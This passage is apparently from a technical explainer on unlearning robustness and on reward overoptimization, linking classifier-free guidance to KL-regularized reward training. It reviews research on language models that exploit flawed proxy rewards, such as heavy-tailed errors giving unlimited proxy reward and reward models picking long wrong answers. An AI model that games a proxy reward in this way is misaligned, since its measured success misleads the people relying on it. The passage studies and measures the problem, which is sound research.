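The researchers tuned each method so that accuracy on material the model should keep fell by no more than 5 percent. They used plain text for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so a method had to do more than suppress one format to succeed.

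After retraining, every method's accuracy on held-out facts from the model's original training was at least 88 percent of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. This figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60 percent on questions with four options, a model that knew nothing would still score 25 percent by guessing, which is 42 percent of the original model's score. Even so, most of the information clearly survived.

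Deeb and Roger also tested invented birthdays that they had taught the model by fine-tuning just before unlearning. Their results suggest that unlearning can look more robust for such recently added facts, so tests that rely on them may overstate its robustness. The relearning experiments in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* are consistent with the main result.

This test is harder to apply to a disposition such as sycophancy. Researchers can divide independent facts so that retraining on some does not teach the others, but examples of sycophancy share a general pattern, so retraining on a few could teach the whole tendency even to a model that had never had it. Testing whether an edit removed a disposition would therefore still require a comparison with a model that never learned it.

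## What guidance results say about reward overoptimization

Developers usually adapt a language model by training it to raise a reward, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. The ideal result is a tilted distribution with the same formula as guidance. The damage from strong guidance is only partly the same problem as reward overoptimization, because guidance can reduce variety or miss its target even when nothing is wrong with the reward.

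### The shared formula

KL-regularized training looks for the distribution π that maximizes

(average of r under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the original model, r is the reward and β sets the size of the penalty. The optimum is the tilt

π*(x) = π₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves this by rewriting the objective as β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*), which is largest when π equals π*. The same kind of rearrangement showed that the guidance tilt is optimal. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence.

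If the reward is log p(c | x) and training starts from the conditional model p(x | c), the optimum is p(x | c) · p(c | x)^(1/β) / Z, which is the guidance tilt with s = 1/β. A guidance scale of w = 7.5 corresponds to β = 1/6.5, or about 0.15. If training starts from the unconditional model instead, w equals 1/β, and β = 1 gives plain conditional sampling.

### Narrowing, sampling error and proxy error

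A made-up example separates the effects of a tilt from those of a bad reward. A model can give a plain answer, a careful answer, or an answer padded with impressive but false detail. Their gold rewards are 0, 1 and −1, and their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the proxy is right about the first two and badly wrong about the padded one.

| 1/β | Plain | Careful | Padded | Average proxy | Average gold | Average gold if training used the gold reward |
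|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 35% | 61% | 4% | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 15% | 72% | 14% | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1% | 41% | 58% | 1.56 | −0.16 | 0.97 |

In the last column, where the reward is perfect, the model gives the careful answer 97 percent of the time at 1/β = 4. It has lost nearly all its variety, but the gold reward keeps rising, so this is not overoptimization. With the proxy, the gold reward rises at first and then falls below its starting value.

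As 1/β increases, the average gold reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the gold and proxy rewards under the current tilted distribution. The gold reward starts to fall when this covariance becomes negative, meaning that among the outputs that still have substantial probability, a higher proxy reward tends to mean lower quality. This cannot happen if the two rewards are identical, because the covariance is then a variance, but a proxy that agrees well with the gold reward on ordinary outputs can still fail under strong optimization.

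The example also assumes that the sampler produces the tilt exactly. Guided image samplers do not. In the Gaussian example, the deterministic sampler achieved slightly less alignment at w = 8 than at w = 4, even though alignment was the quantity being optimized. An exact tilt rules out such a drop. Plotting the optimized score against steering strength can therefore help locate the problem. If the score falls, the problem is in the sampler or its learned predictions. If it rises while an independent measure of quality falls, the proxy is more likely the cause.

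### How the tails of the error matter

An imperfect proxy does not always lead to overoptimization. Suppose that, in the original model's outputs, the gold reward V follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and the proxy is V plus an independent normal error, also with variance 1. Tilting by the proxy raises the average of V and the average error by 1/β each, so half of the proxy's gain is error, but the gold reward keeps rising as β shrinks. The KL divergence is 1/β², so the gold reward gains √KL, compared with √(2 · KL) for a perfect proxy. At 4 nats, the gains are 2.0 and 2.8.

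Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely when the error in the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. A policy, the distribution from which a trained model picks its outputs, can then gain unlimited proxy reward with almost no increase in KL divergence by producing outputs with enormous positive errors slightly more often.

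Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², and a policy raises this probability to 10/t. Outputs with errors above t then add at least 10 to the average proxy reward, whatever t is.

| t | Original frequency | Raised frequency | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.082 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0013 |

The KL divergence shrinks toward zero as t grows. If the gold reward is light-tailed, its average must then stay close to the original model's, so the policy scores very well on the proxy but is no more useful than before. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the gold reward, and the gold reward has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises the average gold reward without limit.

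Kwa and colleagues add that a heavy tail makes such useless policies possible but does not show that training would find one. They also tested two reward models and found mostly light tails. For the larger, Starling 7B-alpha, rewards for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. They then searched for token sequences with extreme rewards, but the best one was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. However, light-tailed rewards only suggest light-tailed errors, and the reassuring theorem also assumes that errors are independent of quality, which they think is untrue in practice. The padded answer shows why independence matters, since its error is large exactly where quality is low.

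Ordinary guidance avoids the heavy-tail problem when its predictions are exact. For a class label, p(c | x) is at most 1, so the reward log p(c | x) can't exceed 0. A negative prompt reverses the sign, which removes this upper bound, and the tilted distribution can then fail to exist, as in the one-pixel example.

### Measured overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect in language models. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at every level of optimization, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. They then trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labeled by the gold model.

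They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the model's weights, here with the algorithm PPO. With d = √KL, these curves fitted the gold reward:

- Best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)
- RL: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b). With made-up values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of d² = 6.25 nats. Reaching it takes about 1,400 samples, because the KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000, so it was tested on data that wasn't used to choose it.

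Larger proxy reward models and more training data both reduced overoptimization, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's. Gold reward rose and then fell with both RL and best-of-n, but RL needed far more KL divergence for each phase, so equal KL divergence does not mean equal optimization across methods.

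The KL penalty let RL reach a higher proxy reward at a given divergence, as the formula for the optimum predicts, but not a measurably higher gold reward. Its effect on the gold reward resembled stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings. Their gold reward is also a model's score, so the experiments don't measure any gap between that score and what people want.

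Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality and found that the RL curve also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues had no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. The gain in gold reward is then at most

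σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The best of m independent normal draws lies at most about σ · √(2 · log m) above the average, and M comparisons provide information about at most 2M answers. Beyond K ≈ log(pM), further optimization has no more information to use. Going from 1,000 relevant comparisons to a million roughly doubles the KL divergence worth spending, but raises the achievable gain by only about 40 percent.

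Tests of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold reward, and log M explained 99.0 percent. The data therefore support slow growth in the peak more firmly than they support the square root.

The comparison of optimization methods is more relevant to guidance. Besides best-of-n, Aouad and colleagues reweighted 8,192 answers per prompt by e^(r/β), which very closely approximates the theoretical tilt without token-by-token sampling or training. The peak gold reward followed the same law.

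### Reward hacking without training

Best-of-n tilts the original model's distribution toward answers with higher proxy reward. Let u be the share of the original model's answers that have a lower proxy reward than a given answer. The chance that this answer beats n − 1 other random ones is u^(n−1), so best-of-n multiplies its original probability by n · u^(n−1). This has the same form as guidance from the unconditional model, where the condition is "beats a random answer" and w = n − 1.

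Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that as n grows, the average gold reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses once. Although the theorem's name refers to the "inevitability" of reward hacking, it also allows the gold reward to rise forever, to fall from the start, or to fall and then rise. A developer who finds a peak therefore doesn't need to look for a higher one at larger n.

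They also explain that language models can't sample from the ideal tilt because choosing the next token correctly would require summing over every possible continuation of the text. As a substitute, they propose drawing a number from a Poisson distribution, adding one, generating that many answers, and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward. If proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, the KL divergence exceeds that of the ideal tilt by at most 0.007 nats at the same average proxy reward. However, matching the proxy's tilt more closely doesn't correct the proxy's errors, and the gold reward still peaked and then fell.

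HedgeTune, a remedy for overoptimization, uses a sample of gold rewards to find the strength at which the gold reward stops rising. In a synthetic test, the proxy misranked only the top 5 percent of 60,000 answers. With about 50 or more candidates, choosing one at random, with tuned odds favoring higher proxy rewards, gave about 10 percent more gold reward than always taking the one with the highest proxy reward. In tests with trained proxies, some were so poor that the best strength was zero.

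Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used correctness as the gold reward in *From Curiosity to Caution*, so they didn't need a second reward model to judge the result. They drew up to 512 answers per question from Llama 3.2 3B and used a reward model to choose among them. The reward model tended to give higher scores to long, detailed answers, including wrong ones.

The method, called caution, trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so its error serves as a penalty. Each table cell shows the percentage of correct answers with the best number of candidates, then with 512 candidates.

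| Test | Reward model | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3, 71.5 | 82.6, 81.1 | 81.3, 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, 8.5 | 12.3, 10.1 | 13.6, 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3, 1.7 | 18.5, 11.0 | 22.9, 22.1 |

On BigBench-Hard, using the reward model to choose among 512 candidates almost always gave a wrong answer. On both harder tests, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with caution. Some of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting, since it favors answers that present their result in the requested format. The plausibility cutoff in contrastive decoding has a similar purpose.

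### Guidance used to raise a reward

Other researchers have used guidance itself to raise a reward. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, applied it to simulated robots, whose policies choose actions. Their method, CFGRL, trains one diffusion-style network to imitate recorded actions, with and without a label that marks good ones. Guidance toward the label then aims at

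(original policy) · f(advantage)^w / Z

where the advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's average, and f is an increasing function. If f is the exponential, this is the KL-regularized optimum with w = 1/β. Developers normally have to choose β before training, whereas here they can change w afterwards.

One set of tests conditioned the network on a goal for the robot to reach, which required no estimate of the advantage. Raising w from 1 to 3 improved the success rate in 17 of 24 tasks and lowered it in 3, though some differences were within the noise. The success rate rose from 4 to 30 percent in a giant maze and fell from 46 to 41 percent in a maze with teleporters.

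The other tests used a learned estimate of the advantage and labeled an action good if the estimate was at least zero. Performance again improved with w up to a point and then got worse. The tilt can't explain this, as Frans and colleagues partly acknowledge. With a yes-or-no label, f is either 0 or 1, and raising it to any positive power changes nothing, so the change with w must come from the sampler or from errors in the network's predictions. This resembles the example of two separate intervals, where stronger guidance moved samples away from the other class even though the tilt stayed the same. That movement may have helped here if it kept actions away from the boundary with bad ones.

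*Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control* (2025) extends guidance to policies trained with PPO by mixing the logits from a conditional and an unconditional branch. Peysakhovich and Berman (2026) try more directly to steer language models toward an arbitrary reward in *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to write molecules as text, given properties such as weight and solubility. A user then supplies a reward that trades off these properties, and the method steers the model toward it without retraining.

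Ideally, each token's probability would be multiplied by a power of its Q-value, the expected reward if the model chooses that token and then continues as usual. Bayes' rule turns the Q-value into an average, over possible sets of properties y, of

reward(y) · p(token | y) / p(token)

with each set weighted by how likely the unfinished molecule is to end up with it. The method replaces the logarithm of this average with an average of logarithms, each of which is an ordinary guidance term:

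log p_guided(token) = log p(token) + γ · average of A(y) · [log p(token | y) − log p(token)] + constant

The average is over a sample of property sets from real molecules, and A(y) is the reward of property set y, standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Sets with above-average rewards act like prompts, and the rest act like negative prompts.

Averaging logarithms undervalues tokens that are excellent for some outcomes and poor for others. Suppose two property sets have equal weight, and a token is 4 times as likely as usual with the first set and 1/4 as likely with the second. The average ratio is 2.1, but the average logarithm is zero, so guidance doesn't boost the token. Peysakhovich and Berman justify using the average logarithm instead with an inequality that requires positive weights. Standardizing the rewards makes some weights negative, so the final method is only loosely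 related to the Q-value.

Like contrastive decoding, the method excludes rare tokens. It allows only those in the 0.95 nucleus, the smallest set of most likely tokens that together have 95 percent of the unguided model's probability. The table shows results for 24 rewards, scaled so that 0 is the unguided model's score and 1 is the ideal property set's score.

| Method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
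| Guidance with 2 property sets | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Guidance with 8 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Guidance with 64 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| RL, 500 steps | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| RL, 2,000 steps | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Prompting with the ideal properties | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Guidance with 64 property sets came close to the median result of long RL training, and the molecules stayed about as varied as before. This guidance requires a separate run of the network for every property set at every token. Prompting for the ideal properties usually worked better, but guidance did better for four rewards, including some whose ideal properties rarely occur together.

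The reward rose between γ = 1 and γ = 2, then stayed level up to γ = 8. The cutoff may explain this plateau, since guidance can only pick the best token among those likely under the unguided model. The plateau is not evidence that guidance resists overoptimization, because software computed the reward exactly from each molecule's properties, so there was no gap between proxy and gold reward. RL scored above 1 on some rewards by producing molecules very unlike the training data, and Peysakhovich and Berman leave open whether this counts as reward hacking.

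*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) approaches the same optimum with steering vectors. Its method, MISVO, adds a separate vector at each position, just before the model computes its logits, and adjusts the vectors for each prompt to raise the reward. These vectors generally can't reproduce the ideal tilt, because the vector at each position doesn't depend on the tokens generated before it.

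To limit the damage, MISVO penalizes half the variance of the changes in the logits, weighted by the original probabilities. For small changes, this penalty approximates the KL divergence. Raising one logit by 1 adds 0.125 to the penalty if the token's original probability was 50 percent, but only 0.005 if it was 1 percent. The length of a steering vector doesn't capture this difference. The table shows the best reward found for 100 prompts with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, and the KL divergence after the last step.

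| Method | Reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 256 samples | 8.89 | not reported |
| Steering without a penalty | 9.31 | 162 |
| Penalty on vector length | 8.39 | 0.9 |
| MISVO | 9.60 | 47.5 |

MISVO reached a slightly higher reward than unpenalized steering with less than a third of the divergence. The extra divergence therefore didn't raise even the proxy reward, which suggests a problem with the steering or its optimization rather than the reward. By the formula above, best-of-256 diverges by only about 4.5 nats, so steering is an inefficient way to gain reward, although Entesari and colleagues measured its divergence differently. They also used the same reward model to steer and to evaluate, so this test can't detect overoptimization.

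### Which results carry over

Because the formula is the same for images and text, any exact tilt of either gives the highest proxy reward possible at its KL divergence, though each further increase in divergence adds less reward. In both cases, the gold reward falls when its covariance with the proxy turns negative. Aouad and colleagues' reweighting experiment suggests that such a tilt models best-of-n with a learned reward reasonably well.

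Results about samplers are weaker evidence about reward overoptimization. Diffusion samplers miss the tilted distribution because tilting and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise and then tilting. Token-by-token guidance misses it because it ignores what later tokens will make possible. Both errors come from taking local steps toward a global target, but the size or direction of one does not predict the other's.

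Training adds another difference. In most of Gao and colleagues' RL runs, the KL penalty was zero, so the formula's optimum would put all probability on the answers with the highest proxy reward. The runs ended long before that, so the path of training determined the result. The tilt describes where training with a penalty would end if it fully succeeded, and is little help in predicting the result of a run that stops partway.

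The source of the reward also matters. Ordinary guidance takes its implied reward from the generator's own two predictions, and some of their errors cancel or even point toward better images, as results from autoguidance show. A separately trained reward model has its own errors, which nothing cancels. The closest image counterpart to overoptimization in language models is therefore training on a preference score, where Hong and colleagues saw the score rise while realism fell in the larger model. The rise and fall of image quality with w, as measured by FID, is a poorer match because FID also penalizes lost variety, so it can get worse under a tilt even with a perfect reward.

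A direct test would guide a language model with a learned reward, measure a separate gold reward at several guidance strengths, and compare the results with a reweighted pool of answers like Aouad and colleagues'. Any difference in gold reward at the same proxy reward would then come from the way guidance samples. Gao and colleagues listed GeDi, a token-level steering method, among the forms of optimization they had not tested. Frans and colleagues came closest to this test in their robot experiments, where they steered with a learned estimate and measured actual success. But their label was yes-or-no, so a stronger tilt toward a flawed reward can't explain the eventual decline in success.
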